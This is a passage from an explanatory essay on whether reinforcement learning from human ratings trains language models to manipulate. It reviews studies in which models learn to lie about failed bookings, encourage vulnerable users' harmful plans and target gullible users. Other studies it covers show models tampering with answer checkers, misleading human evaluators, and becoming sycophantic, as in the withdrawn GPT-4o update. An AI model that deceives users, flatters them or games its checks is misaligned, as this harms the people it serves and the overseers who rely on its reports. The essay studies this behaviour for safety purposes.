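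The difference comes from the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Making the false report certain incurs a penalty of β times ln(1/p₀). For a starting probability of 1%, the penalty is 0.46, which is less than the 0.8 gained in reward, but for one in a million it is 1.38, which is more. The optimal policies in the previous section faced no such penalty, and without it the best policy lies after every failed call, whatever the starting probability. Korbak and colleagues compare the penalised version to updating a belief on evidence, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. They doubt that reward maximisation is a good way to think about fine-tuning language models.

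The penalty gives less protection than the 0.3% might suggest. An assistant with that rate would send about 3,000 false confirmations in a million failed calls, compared with one from the starting model. The rate is also very sensitive to β. Halving β to 0.05 raises the false confirmation rate to about 90% for the assistant that started at one in a million. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes how, as β goes to zero, the optimal policy concentrates on the highest-reward responses among those the starting model could produce at all. Because a softmax gives every possible message some probability above zero, that restriction doesn't exclude any message in principle.

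### Rare behaviour in real language models

An experiment on language models, which are far more complicated than a pair of logits, found much the same dependence on where training starts. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) trained four small models from the Qwen family to produce one exact line from the film *Forrest Gump*. An output earned a reward for containing the whole line, less a penalty for rambling, and nothing for coming close.

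| Model | Chance of producing the line before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The largest model learned nothing from the reward because it never wrote the line. (A zero here means the line didn't appear in 10,000 samples, so its true probability could still be as high as one in a few thousand.) The four models differ in more than their starting probabilities, so Clay and colleagues also changed each model's starting probability. When they first showed the largest model enough examples to raise its rate to 42.8%, the same reward raised it to 100%. When they first trained the models to avoid the line, all four started at zero, and the reward didn't raise their rates.

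This is good evidence that training only reinforces what it samples. But misleading people is not an arbitrary target like a film quotation, since human writing contains many examples of people covering up mistakes and very few repetitions of any particular film line.

The same experiments show a way around the problem. Clay and colleagues replaced the all-or-nothing reward with one based on edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions separating the output from the target, so that near misses earned some reward. The model that had reached only 10% then reached nearly 50%. The effect was larger on a competition mathematics problem. A 7-billion-parameter model began with the right answer 3.92% of the time, and a reward for the final answer alone raised this to 10.2%. With partial credit for five intermediate steps, it reached 92.2%, sometimes by combining steps into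 solutions that differed from the reference. The starting probability clearly isn't the only factor, since a slightly lower one had been enough for almost complete success on the film line.

Theoretical work also supports the value of partial credit. In *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026) study a simplified language model that must produce one correct sequence. If only the complete sequence is rewarded, the number of scored attempts needed grows in proportion to one over the model's initial probability of producing it. If that probability is barely above chance, the number can grow exponentially with the sequence's length. Scoring each step removes that exponential growth. For example, six choices that each have a one-in-ten chance of being right have a one-in-a-million chance of all being right. If the model could learn whether each choice was right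 before making the next, it would need about ten tries per choice, or sixty in all.

Whether manipulation can develop in this way depends on whether partial deception is rewarded. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that after a failed call users rate "this sometimes takes a moment" 0.3, "your confirmation should arrive shortly" 0.6 and "booked" 0.9. Training could then move the assistant towards the lie in steps, because each message would be fairly likely once the one before it had been reinforced. A deception that works only when it is complete, such as a confirmation that needs every flight detail to fit, cannot be learned in steps like these.

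### How far the objection goes

The objection shows that the incentive alone is not enough to predict manipulation. With a reward gap of 0.8, an assistant could lie after almost every failed call or almost never, and under a KL penalty either behaviour may be optimal. Predicting what a particular system will do requires knowing roughly how likely the behaviour was before training and how many chances it had to occur during training.

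For language models, neither number is obvious. Turner says in the essay that he had not yet analysed reinforcement learning that starts from a pretrained language model, which is now the normal case. *Instruction-Conditioned Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distillation to an Unconditioned Policy* (2026) summarises findings that reinforcement learning mostly makes a language model more reliable at producing outputs it could already produce. If so, the risk of manipulation after training depends heavily on how much manipulation the starting model can already produce. The same paper treats narrow exploration as a defect and calls for more directed ways of exploring. Limited exploration is therefore an unreliable safeguard, since developers want to remove it for reasons unrelated to manipulation.

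The two-message calculation also leaves out generalisation between situations. It gives each message in each situation its own logit, so reinforcing a message in one situation has no effect in others. A neural network uses the same parameters to produce every message. If users reward cheerful, confident confirmations after successful calls, the updates may also make "booked" more likely after failed calls, even if the assistant has never written it there. Oliver Sourbut raised this exception in the discussion under Turner's essay, where he wrote that an untried action gets no reinforcement of its own but can become more likely as a side effect of how the network generalises. He added that getting enough exploration is about half the point of a reinforcement learning algorithm.

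In a more speculative version of the objection, the system itself limits what it explores. One commenter wrote a story about how this might happen, which Turner found plausible. In the story, developers train a system on human approval, and early training strengthens honest and friendly behaviour. Later the system realises that tricking the rater would also earn approval. Because it now cares about honesty, it avoids anything resembling a trick, so that training can't turn it into a system that tricks people. Daniel Filan doubted this because complicated environments also reward trying new things, which would push the system towards subtle manipulation. Turner thought that a system could learn to try new things except where they would obviously corrupt its values. The story applies only to a system that understands its own training and already has fairly firm values, so it doesn't explain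 why a less sophisticated assistant would stay honest.

Other critics think that getting a good rating differs from doing a good job so often that training will sample cases where it does. Paul Christiano and Lukas Finnveden argued this in reply to the essay.

Both sides can accept the mathematics. They disagree about how often training samples manipulation that earns a reward, and about whether the habits that training strengthens carry over to situations it didn't include. They also disagree about how much difference a longer training horizon, a better model of the observer, or greater general capability makes.

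## Does training sample rewarded manipulation often enough?

Replying to Turner in the discussion under *Reward is not the optimization target*, Christiano argued that incomplete exploration could lead a system to pursue its task instead of its reward only if reward and task matched perfectly in practice, which he called "an extremely strong condition". He expects gradient descent to favour policies that choose whatever they predict will be rewarded.

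Finnveden distinguished two kinds of mismatch between reward and the intended task. Reward might match the task except in a few situations where the wrong action gets a huge reward, such as when an AI can seize control of the reward itself. A system could go through training without ever meeting one of these situations. Reward might instead differ slightly from the task all the time. Finnveden thought that human feedback is like this, because a system can almost always get slightly more reward by working out which action will be rated highest.

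The booking assistant could face both kinds. If the reservation tool fails in one conversation in a thousand, lying about it adds only 0.0008 to the average rating. Suppose the assistant could also gain 0.05 in every conversation by slightly overpraising the user's choice of hotel. The praise would add about sixty times as much to the average rating, and training would sample it constantly.

Steve Byrnes replied that regularization, which is any pressure in training towards some kinds of solution over others, could favour a policy even if another one consistently earned slightly more reward. He also argued that a system that has come to want to complete its task may avoid cases where something else is rewarded, as a person might avoid an addictive drug. This is similar to the story about the honest system that avoids tricking its rater. Byrnes didn't find this reassuring, because the system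 could protect its goals before its developers had got them right. Ngo agreed, and added that even a system that doesn't deliberately avoid such cases may learn goals other than reward before training converges.

These counter-replies are mostly about what a system ends up wanting, but a system can learn to flatter people without wanting reward. Deliberate avoidance also works better against rare temptations than constant ones. Even if a chatbot could stay away from the controls of its own reward, it would still regularly talk to users who like praise.

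The point about regularization is stronger. Under the KL penalty described earlier, with β at 0.1, a reward gap of 0.05 multiplies the odds of the flattering reply by only about 1.6. A reply that the assistant gave half the time would rise to about 62% and stay there, however often training sampled it. But developers often train in rounds, and if each round measures the penalty relative to the model from the previous round, the changes compound. Sixteen such rounds would multiply the odds by about 3,000, as much as a single round with a gap of 0.8.

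### From flattery to falsehood in small steps

Repeated training can also produce behaviour that the starting model almost never shows. Suppose a user asks a chatbot about their plan to open a café. The chatbot could list the plan's weaknesses, mention them gently, leave them out, predict that the café will succeed, or invent figures about local demand to support that prediction. The user rates each of these replies higher than the one before. Before this training, the chatbot usually lists the weaknesses, and each later reply is one-twentieth as likely as the one before, so it invents figures about once in 160,000 replies.

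Now suppose the developers collect 1,600 replies, keep the best-rated sixteenth and train the chatbot to imitate them. About 80 of the replies will be one step more flattering than usual, and these will make up most of the 100 that the developers keep. The next version will therefore usually mention weaknesses gently. If one reply in twenty goes a step further in each round, the chatbot will usually invent figures after four rounds. The developers will have sampled only 6,400 replies by then, and the original chatbot would have had about a 4% chance of inventing figures even once in that many.

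This route works only if every step raises the rating and the chatbot is always fairly likely to try the next one. But users might find heavy praise suspicious and rate it lower, or safety training might make the chatbot far less willing to invent a fact than to omit one. In either case, the chatbot could end up flattering users without ever fabricating anything.

Current training can produce at least the early steps toward manipulation. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) reviews studies in which some kinds of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user, grew stronger after training on human preferences. It notes that most of this evidence is observational and doesn't establish whether the learned reward, the optimization algorithm or both caused the increase.

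### Training chatbots on gameable ratings

Williams and colleagues tested whether training would make an initially well-behaved model behave much worse. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a fairly small model from Meta that had already had safety training, with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO). KTO uses replies individually labelled good or bad, so it can be applied to the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that companies collect from users.

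In each round, the model talked to simulated users, who rated its messages. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations became good examples and the worst-rated sixteenth became bad ones. The model then trained on these for one pass before the next round. Most runs used 160 conversations per environment in each round, which gave ten good examples and ten bad ones. The model received no demonstrations of manipulation and no bonus for trying new things, so it explored only through the randomness in its replies.

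There were four environments.

| Environment | The user's situation | Why harmful replies earn good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy-talk | Tempted by something harmful, such as gambling, drugs or theft | The user wants approval | To encourage the user |
| Booking-assistance | Wants a booking, but the tool fails out of sight | The user dislikes hearing about errors | To claim success, ignore the failure or cast doubt on the plan |
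| Action-advice | Unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time | Users who try it have a good experience and rate later messages higher | To leave out the drawbacks |
| Political-questions | Asks a question that reveals a political opinion | The user wants agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote about 128,000 opening situations for these conversations. The trained model never saw the same one twice, so it couldn't succeed by memorizing which reply worked in each.

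Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem was thinking of taking medication from work and selling it to buy lottery tickets. The trained model called this a temporary loan and advised her how to keep anyone from noticing.

Williams and colleagues were surprised that this happened so quickly, because the highest-rated replies were often the opposite of what safety training had taught the model. They suggest that KTO is good at finding small changes that raise the rating of acceptable replies, which is the gradual route from the café example. They found similar results with Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters. A simpler method, which trained models only to imitate the best-rated conversations, also gave similar results, though the models learned more slowly and less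 reliably.

### When only a few users are gameable

In the first therapy experiments every user rewarded encouragement, which is unrealistic because many people would rather hear a difficult truth from a therapist. Williams and colleagues therefore ran versions with two kinds of user. Gameable users gave good ratings to encouragement even when it was harmful, while the others preferred appropriate advice. The model could read a short profile of each user, which described the gameable ones as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent.

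Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and behaved normally with everyone else. If these runs used the standard 160 conversations per environment, each round would have included only about three gameable users per environment.

The profile matters because it changes which behaviour training rewards. Suppose encouragement raises a gameable user's rating by 0.4 and lowers anyone else's by 0.4. If the model can't tell users apart and only 2% are gameable, encouraging everyone lowers the average rating by 0.384, so training will discourage it. If the model can tell them apart, it can encourage only the gameable users and raise their ratings by 0.4 without lowering anyone else's. Training can therefore reward manipulation even if most users reward honesty.

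The model could also learn to target gameable users from a cue unrelated to gullibility. In a follow-up where half the users were gameable, the profiles differed only in favourite colour, which was red for gameable users and blue for the others. The model learned to target the users who liked red, and it learned faster than when the profiles described gullibility. Williams and colleagues think the word "gullible" may have made the model more careful and so less likely to try harmful replies. If so, safety training slowed the learning by reducing exploration, but didn't prevent it.

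In another version, gameable and other users had identical opening messages and no profile, so the model had to distinguish them during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% with the others. Williams and colleagues expect these rates to depend on how common gameable users are, because if a model can't reliably tell users apart, encouragement earns less reward on average when most users dislike it.

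### Safety data and filters

Williams and colleagues tried to stop the model from exploring the worst behaviour by adding examples from two public safety datasets to its training data. Harmful behaviour remained common even when these examples made up 75% of the data. The added examples improved the model's scores on standard safety tests, so those scores could mislead a developer who relied on them.

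Williams and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, read the best-rated conversations before each update and remove any it judged harmful. They tested several versions of this filter, including one that used the removed conversations as bad examples. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was clearly the best.

In the booking environment, the filter stopped the model from lying about successful bookings, but the model learned to steer users away from booking instead. In the talk *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, Carroll (2024) gave the example of a user who wanted tickets to an international film festival. The model replied that reading subtitles for several films can be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film first.

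The filter missed this even though its input included the tool's error and its instructions defined hiding an error from the user as deception. Carroll compared the problem to whack-a-mole. Removing one strategy leaves the incentive in place, so training strengthens the next strategy that earns a good rating and gets past the filter.

In the therapy results, the filter did remove most of the seriously harmful conversations before training could reward them, and those that remained were mostly borderline. Seriously harmful replies still became common. This is a problem for a literal reading of the sampling argument, because rewarding mild versions of a behaviour was apparently enough to encourage severe ones.

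### How far the simulations carry

These experiments are good evidence that a small amount of ordinary random sampling can turn a safety-trained model into a manipulative one, but much weaker evidence about how often this would happen in practice. Williams and colleagues designed the feedback to reward harmful behaviour, and no real users took part. Their stated aim was to show that manipulation can emerge in plausible settings, not to estimate how common it is.

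Of the four environments, therapy-talk and booking-assistance are the better tests of exploration because the starting model behaved well in them. But the model already gave some bad advice in action-advice and was quite sycophantic about politics, so training could reinforce those behaviors from the first round.

The constant tool failures in booking-assistance are also a limitation. If the tool failed in one conversation in a thousand, a developer would need 160,000 conversations to see as many failures as one standard round contained. That isn't many for a popular service, but lies would also stand out less, because a false "booked" gets about the same rating as a true one and would rarely be among the best-rated sixteenth of all conversations. Honest admissions of failure would probably be among the worst-rated. Training would then discourage honesty after failures, and the model might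 instead lie or ask another question about seat preferences.

The simulated ratings for therapy are harder to defend, but the 2% result makes their realism less important. A small minority of real users who rewarded encouragement would be enough to teach the model to manipulate, provided that it could recognize them.

### Changing how often the bad strategy appears

Other experiments vary the starting conditions directly. Most study specification gaming, which many researchers call reward hacking, where a system scores well by an unintended route. The systems cheat on automated tests rather than mislead people in conversation, so the results apply to manipulation only by analogy. But automated tests make it easy to measure exactly how often a model cheats before, during and after training.

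*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gives models an arithmetic puzzle in which they must combine a set of numbers to reach a target. The model receives one file with the puzzle and another with the program that checks the answer. It earns the reward if the check passes, so it can succeed either by solving the puzzle or by tampering with one of the files.

Of eight models trained directly with reinforcement learning, only two learned to cheat, while the other six got better at the puzzles. All eight had the same opportunity and incentive to cheat, so this result supports Turner's side.

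Khalifa and colleagues then took the models that hadn't learned to cheat and, before reinforcement learning, trained them to imitate about 15,600 solutions from a stronger model. Fewer than 200 of these solutions (about 1.2%) were cheats, included because Khalifa and colleagues followed the common practice of keeping every solution that passed the check. The models still almost never cheated after this stage. But once reinforcement learning began, several started cheating within about 100 steps, and two ended up cheating more than 96% of the time.

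Chatbot developers could make the same mistake with ratings. If they select training examples by how much users liked them, they will include some replies that users liked because the replies misled them. A test of the chatbot before reinforcement learning might show no sign of a problem.

More cheating in the examples generally led to earlier cheating during reinforcement learning. In a second experiment on three small models, Khalifa and colleagues used 2,000 examples each time, of which 5%, 10% or 20% showed cheating. All three models started cheating latest with the 5% share. Llama-3.2-3B eventually cheated about 80% of the time whatever the share. The other two eventually cheated about 19% and 40% of the time with the 5% share, and roughly 45% to 52% of the time with the larger shares.

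Llama-3.1-8B was an exception and almost never cheated, even after imitating the contaminated solutions. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that its earlier training may explain this, but they didn't test that.

The examples also affected how the models cheated. A model that had imitated the contaminated solutions almost always rewrote the checking program to accept anything. A model that had learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone changed the puzzle's target to a number it could reach. Changing the target is closer to an honest attempt, since the model still has to do some arithmetic, and this may be why random sampling found it.

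### Why the starting rate is not enough

In the two-message calculation, learning time depended heavily on how often the assistant lied at the start. Real training runs are more complicated. For *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) collected 325 runs in which two small Qwen models learned to solve programming problems that had loopholes. In one set of problems, the model could write its own test and pass that instead of the real one. In the other, it could see a few of the tests and write a program that just returned the expected answers.

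The researchers recorded the first training step at which at least half of the model's attempts were cheats. Some models that cheated more often at the start took longer to reach this point than models that cheated less. Even repeated runs with the same model and settings reached it at different times.

One reason is that a single starting rate can combine several behaviours. In the problems with visible tests, many of the early attempts that passed only those tests were just incorrect programs. Deliberately copying the expected answers was much rarer at first but eventually became dominant. A developer who looked only at the total would have been measuring mostly incorrect programs. Similarly, an overall rate of misleading replies could combine honest mistakes with the kind of lie that training will strengthen.

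Deng and colleagues found that more attempts per problem could make cheating take over earlier. If a model cheats in one attempt in a thousand, the chance of at least one cheat is about 1.6% in 16 attempts and about 6.2% in 64. Developers have good reason to use more attempts, because they also make the model more likely to find a correct solution to a hard problem.

Training also reinforces a successful cheat much more strongly when every honest attempt at the same problem fails. The training method subtracts the average reward for the problem from each attempt's reward, then divides by the standard deviation. If half of 16 attempts succeed, each success gets a score of 1, but if only one succeeds, it gets about 3.9.

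Giving models easy problems first led to earlier cheating than many other orders. Deng and colleagues suggest this may be because the hard problems are then grouped late in training, when few correct solutions compete with the cheats. They used a simulator to help choose the order of problems, which delayed the point at which cheating took over by an average of 96.6%.

A failed booking is like a problem with no correct solution, because no honest message can give the user a ticket. If users rate every honest reply badly, even a rare lie will get a higher rating than the honest ones. Developers could reduce this advantage by training raters to reward clear admissions of failure, or by giving the assistant something useful to offer, such as another flight.

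Rewards on one problem also affected behaviour on others, which the two-message calculation left out. Deng and colleagues identified the problems where rewarding a cheat most increased cheating elsewhere. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) reports that this influence between situations can suppress reward hacking as well as amplify it.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds new behaviour

The findings above suggest that reinforcement learning only strengthens what the starting model can already do. If so, developers might be able to estimate the risk by sampling that model many times. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues instead that a model gets better at small tasks it can already sometimes solve, then combines them into longer chains of reasoning that the starting model never produced.

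Manipulation could develop in the same way. A chatbot might already be able to guess what a user wants to hear, leave out an inconvenient fact and change the subject. It might never have combined these skills into a plan to hide an error from the user. Testing the starting model for the complete plan would then miss the risk. Testing for the separate skills might not help much either, since almost every capable chatbot has them.

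In comparisons of released models, more reinforcement learning goes along with more cheating. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a related model with additional reinforcement learning, and finds that R1-Zero exploits loopholes substantially more often on the same tasks. V3 may already have done this occasionally, so the comparison doesn't establish whether the behaviour was new.

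Developers can hold a model close to its starting behaviour during training, but this can prevent useful learning as well as reward hacking. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes an experiment on programming tasks in which the model had a measured hacking rate of 0.0% before reinforcement learning. Increasing the KL penalty suppressed hacking but also prevented most of the useful learning, keeping the model's accuracy within three percentage points of where it had started. A more selective method, which kept the model close to its starting behaviour only under its default prompt, also suppressed hacking under the prompt used for training.

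Models can also explore within a single task, without any change to their weights. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) had models play a series of games that contained loopholes and let them remember earlier games. Three models often needed several wins and losses before they found a loophole, but once they had used one, they almost always used it again. Two others never cheated in this setting. If developers reward whole sequences like these, one training example can contain many attempts to find a loophole. A chatbot that talks to the same user for weeks could similarly learn what that user believes and which replies the user likes, so the number of conversations in training may understate how much it has explored.

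## Evidence from human raters and released chatbots

Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users in their experiments to reward harmful replies. Real people might notice more of a chatbot's errors or prefer honest answers, either of which would weaken or remove the incentive.

Many stories describe released chatbots flattering or misleading people, but they are weak evidence about training, because a chatbot can pick up the same habits from human writing. Comparing the same model before and after one stage of training shows what that stage added. For example, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured how often chatbots flatter people who ask for personal advice. Tülu 3, an open model, scored 74.5% just before its training on preferences and 73.7% just after, so that stage barely changed its score. The released version scored 74.0%, and someone who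 tested only that version could easily have blamed the training on preferences.

### What users reward

The best evidence about real users comes from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) sampled more than 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. They used a language model to flag conversations that could distort the user's beliefs, those in which the user handed moral judgements to the chatbot, and those in which the user handed it important personal decisions. All three kinds got a thumbs up more often than the average rated conversation. The pattern held across subject areas, so it isn't just because people rate personal chats more kindly than coding help.

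Not all of this is manipulation. Someone who asks a chatbot to write every message to a new partner may be giving up too much control, but nobody has misled them. Conversations that could distort a user's beliefs are closer to manipulation. In such conversations, drawn from a separate sample of 1.5 million, the chatbot mostly confirmed what users already suspected and rarely invented facts. For example, when some users thought that relatives or colleagues were spying on them, the chatbot treated technical glitches as proof. Severe cases were rare, at about one conversation in 1,300.

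Conversations in which users had visibly adopted a false belief also got above-average ratings. But ratings were well below average when users showed signs of having acted against their own values on the chatbot's advice, often by saying they regretted it. So real users give bad influence low ratings when they notice it, but they have no reason to do so while they still believe the chatbot.

These ratings don't measure the size of the incentive. In the booking example, the incentive was the difference between the ratings the same user would give the false message and the honest one. Sharma and colleagues know only how people rated the conversations they had, and people who look for validation might give high ratings whatever the chatbot tells them. Users who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't.

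Developers often train chatbots with a preference model (the fitted reward function in RLHF) instead of directly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and they may train that model to value honesty as well. Sharma and colleagues tested such a model on 360 prompts chosen to tempt a chatbot into disempowering replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered each prompt 32 times, and the researchers selected the reply that the preference model scored highest from sets of increasing size. Selecting from larger sets changed the share of disempowering replies little. Users' thumbs ratings seem to favour disempowering conversations, while this preference model was roughly neutral, so the incentive depends on how developers turn people's reactions into a reward.

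### Training on human approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked whether ordinary RLHF makes a model better at convincing people that its wrong answers are right. In one task, a 7-billion-parameter model answered a question about a long passage by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. In the other, a model of the same size wrote short programs.

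The researchers trained two versions of the reading model, one with a reward model that imitated people's judgements of similar arguments and one with a reward model fitted to people's general preferences between chatbot responses. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because a pilot study showed that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests. After training, 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience judged the outputs. They had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program, earned more for correct judgements, and didn't know which version of the model they were judging.

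| Task and training reward | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after | All judgements that were mistaken, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The share of outputs that people approved rose by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points, but the models barely became more accurate. With the first reward, the readers did worse than chance.

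The figures for accepted wrong outputs cover only questions that the models got wrong both before and after training, so they don't reflect a change in which questions the models failed. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they hadn't become lazier. After training, the reading model was better at inventing evidence and keeping its arguments consistent. Some of the trained programming model's faulty programs passed every test that an evaluator wrote, even though the model had never seen those tests.

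This looked like the inflated ratings that Lang and colleagues had described in theory, but with real people. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later examined the code and found serious problems. Carroll had also worked on the simulated-user experiments. All three accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but they doubt that this experiment shows how often standard RLHF leads a model to act on that incentive.

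In the reading task, the stories averaged about 5,000 tokens (pieces of words), but the code cut each one to fewer than 500 before passing it to the model being trained. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o check the shortened stories, and it judged that about 86% to 88% no longer contained enough information to settle the question. The reward model was given none of the story. The model being trained could therefore seldom work out the right answer, and the reward model couldn't identify it, so training could reward almost nothing but persuasive argument.

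Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full story, switched to a newer model, and asked it to reason before answering. Training with the general reward model then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. In the original version of this experiment, accuracy had gone from about 52% to about 50%, which is chance with two options. The reward rose in both versions, but in the repaired version it rose because the model got better at the task.

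They attribute the original effect entirely to the missing text, but their results don't fully support this. When they cut the text again but kept the newer model and the new prompts, accuracy stayed close to chance, but training no longer had the combined effect of increasing the reward and making the answers less accurate, so the model or the prompts must also have made some difference. They also reran only one of the three experiments, and did so without the human evaluators. In the programming task, they found that the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs. This may have encouraged the dense code that evaluators found hard to check, but nobody has shown that the programming result disappears without those limits.

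Wen and colleagues replied that the reward models' flaws were part of the design, because real evaluators also have too little time and information. This is a fair defence of using a reward model that can't check the source, but a weaker one of hiding most of the source from the model that has to answer. Their paper mentions neither restriction. The results still support the narrower finding that a model may learn to mislead people when it can't earn approval honestly, much like the booking assistant whose tool always fails. When an honest answer was possible and the reward model could recognise it, training favoured accuracy.

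### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

Chandna and colleagues distinguish between paid annotators, whose feedback standard RLHF uses, and users, who rate replies to their own questions. They think training on user feedback has already made released products misleading. The best-documented case is an update to GPT-4o, a model in OpenAI's ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

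OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company had added a reward signal to training based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. It had also changed how the model used memory and given it fresher data, among other things. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

A small change in weighting can have this effect. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest reply 0.2 higher than a flattering one, while thumbs ratings score the flattering reply 0.4 higher. (OpenAI hasn't published the real numbers.) If thumbs ratings make up 30% of the total reward, the honest reply still scores higher overall, by 0.02. At 40%, the flattering reply scores higher by 0.04, so training starts to favour it even though neither signal's scores have changed.

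OpenAI's usual tests generally looked good before the release, but none of the tests it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. Some of its expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway because the small number of users who had tried it seemed to like it. Their response is a further sign that real feedback can favour sycophancy, though they may have liked some other part of the update.

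The cause of GPT-4o's sycophancy is less certain than people often assume. OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In its longer account, OpenAI called its diagnosis an "early assessment" and said each change may have contributed. It also said that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect.

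OpenAI could compare the model with its previous version, so this is better evidence than a collection of odd conversations. But several things had changed between the two versions. To isolate the effect of the thumbs signal, OpenAI would have to train two versions that differed only in that signal, and it reports no such comparison. The episode makes it likely that user feedback contributed to the sycophancy, but does not show how much.

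### Sycophancy before and after preference training

Researchers can make cleaner comparisons with open models whose developers release a copy after each stage of training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text. It then learns to imitate example replies in supervised fine-tuning, and in preference training it learns from pairs of replies, one preferred and one rejected. Yang and colleagues tested three families of models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, after each stage. The table shows their sycophancy scores just before and just after preference training.

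| Test of sycophancy | SmolLM3 | OLMo 3 | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning a correct answer when the user objects | 53.4% → 48.0% | 60.5% → 63.8% | 50.9% → 45.1% |
| Agreeing with the user's stated opinions | 91.8% → 91.8% | 79.6% → 81.8% | 84.8% → 92.0% |
| Flattering or sparing the user in personal advice | 76.6% → 74.2% | 83.9% → 87.9% | 74.5% → 73.7% |

Preference training raised sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average, and lowered it in another four. Most of the sycophancy was present before preference training. On personal advice, Tülu 3's sycophancy rose from 47.5% to 74.5% during supervised fine-tuning, when the model was only imitating examples. The largest later increase came after preference training, during OLMo 3's reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which developers use to improve reasoning. The model's agreement with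 users' opinions rose by 11.7 points in that stage, which is hard to explain as a response to raters who like agreement.

Yet the preference data contained some incentive for sycophancy. Yang and colleagues found a pattern of internal activity that distinguished agreeing with a user from disagreeing, and confirmed that strengthening or weakening it generally changed the models' replies in the expected direction. In all three families, the preferred replies matched this pattern more closely on average than the rejected ones. If the pattern is a good measure of sycophancy, the data slightly favoured sycophancy even where preference training didn't make the model more sycophantic. The supervised fine-tuning examples matched the pattern about as closely as the preference data, and the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many of them.

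Human preferences may still have shaped those examples, because many were written by other chatbots that had gone through preference training. A model that imitates the examples could pick up habits that raters had rewarded in an earlier model, and the comparison would count these as effects of imitation. Yang and colleagues can't trace this influence because the companies behind the older chatbots haven't published their training data.

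Earlier studies disagreed about where sycophancy comes from, partly because they measured different things. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, separate how firmly a model holds an answer from how strongly a user's suggestion moves it. The firmness, which they call the gap, is

log p(own answer) − log p(suggested answer)

before the suggestion. The push is the amount by which the suggestion reduces this gap. A model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the gap. Suppose a model has a gap of 2 and a suggestion pushes it by 3, so it switches. If training raises the gap to 4 and leaves the push at 3, the model will keep its answer. It will look less sycophantic, although the user's opinion influences it as much as before.

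Yao and colleagues tested 13 versions of models from five families on multiple-choice questions. Every model that had only been pretrained deferred to a suggestion placed before the question, and deferred more when the suggestion was attributed to a professor than to an unreliable source. These models mostly kept their answers when the user instead objected afterward without giving a reason or another option. Every version with further training gave up correct answers more often than the pretrained model it came from, including versions without preference training. Preference training therefore can't be the only cause of this tendency, though it may strengthen it. Yao and colleagues cite another 2026 study, by Blank and colleagues, which found that giving in to such challenges increased mainly during preference training.

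Yang and colleagues, by contrast, found that pretrained models often gave in when users objected. Their test used increasingly forceful objections, some with reasons and citations, so the models were responding to more than simple disagreement.

If much of a model's sycophancy is already present before preference training, preventing that training from adding more will leave most of it in place. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* proposes a training change that blocks any rise in agreement with the user while otherwise staying as close as possible to the policy that normal training would produce. This limit would have little effect on personal advice from a model like Tülu 3, whose score in that area didn't rise during preference training. Developers would also have to change the examples that the model imitates.

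The small effects in open models are also weaker evidence against the inference than they may seem. Developers usually collect all the pairs of replies before this kind of preference training begins, so the model can't produce a new form of flattery, receive a better rating for it and learn to use it more. Williams and colleagues' models could do this in every round, and so could a chatbot whose developers repeatedly retrain it on its users' latest ratings.

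## Would a trained system manipulate in situations it was not trained on?

Suppose training has taught the booking assistant to write "booked" when the booking tool fails, and the airline then has it handle refunds. The refund tool fails, and the customer can't see the error. Nobody has rewarded the assistant for writing "refunded", so whether it does depends on what it learned in training.

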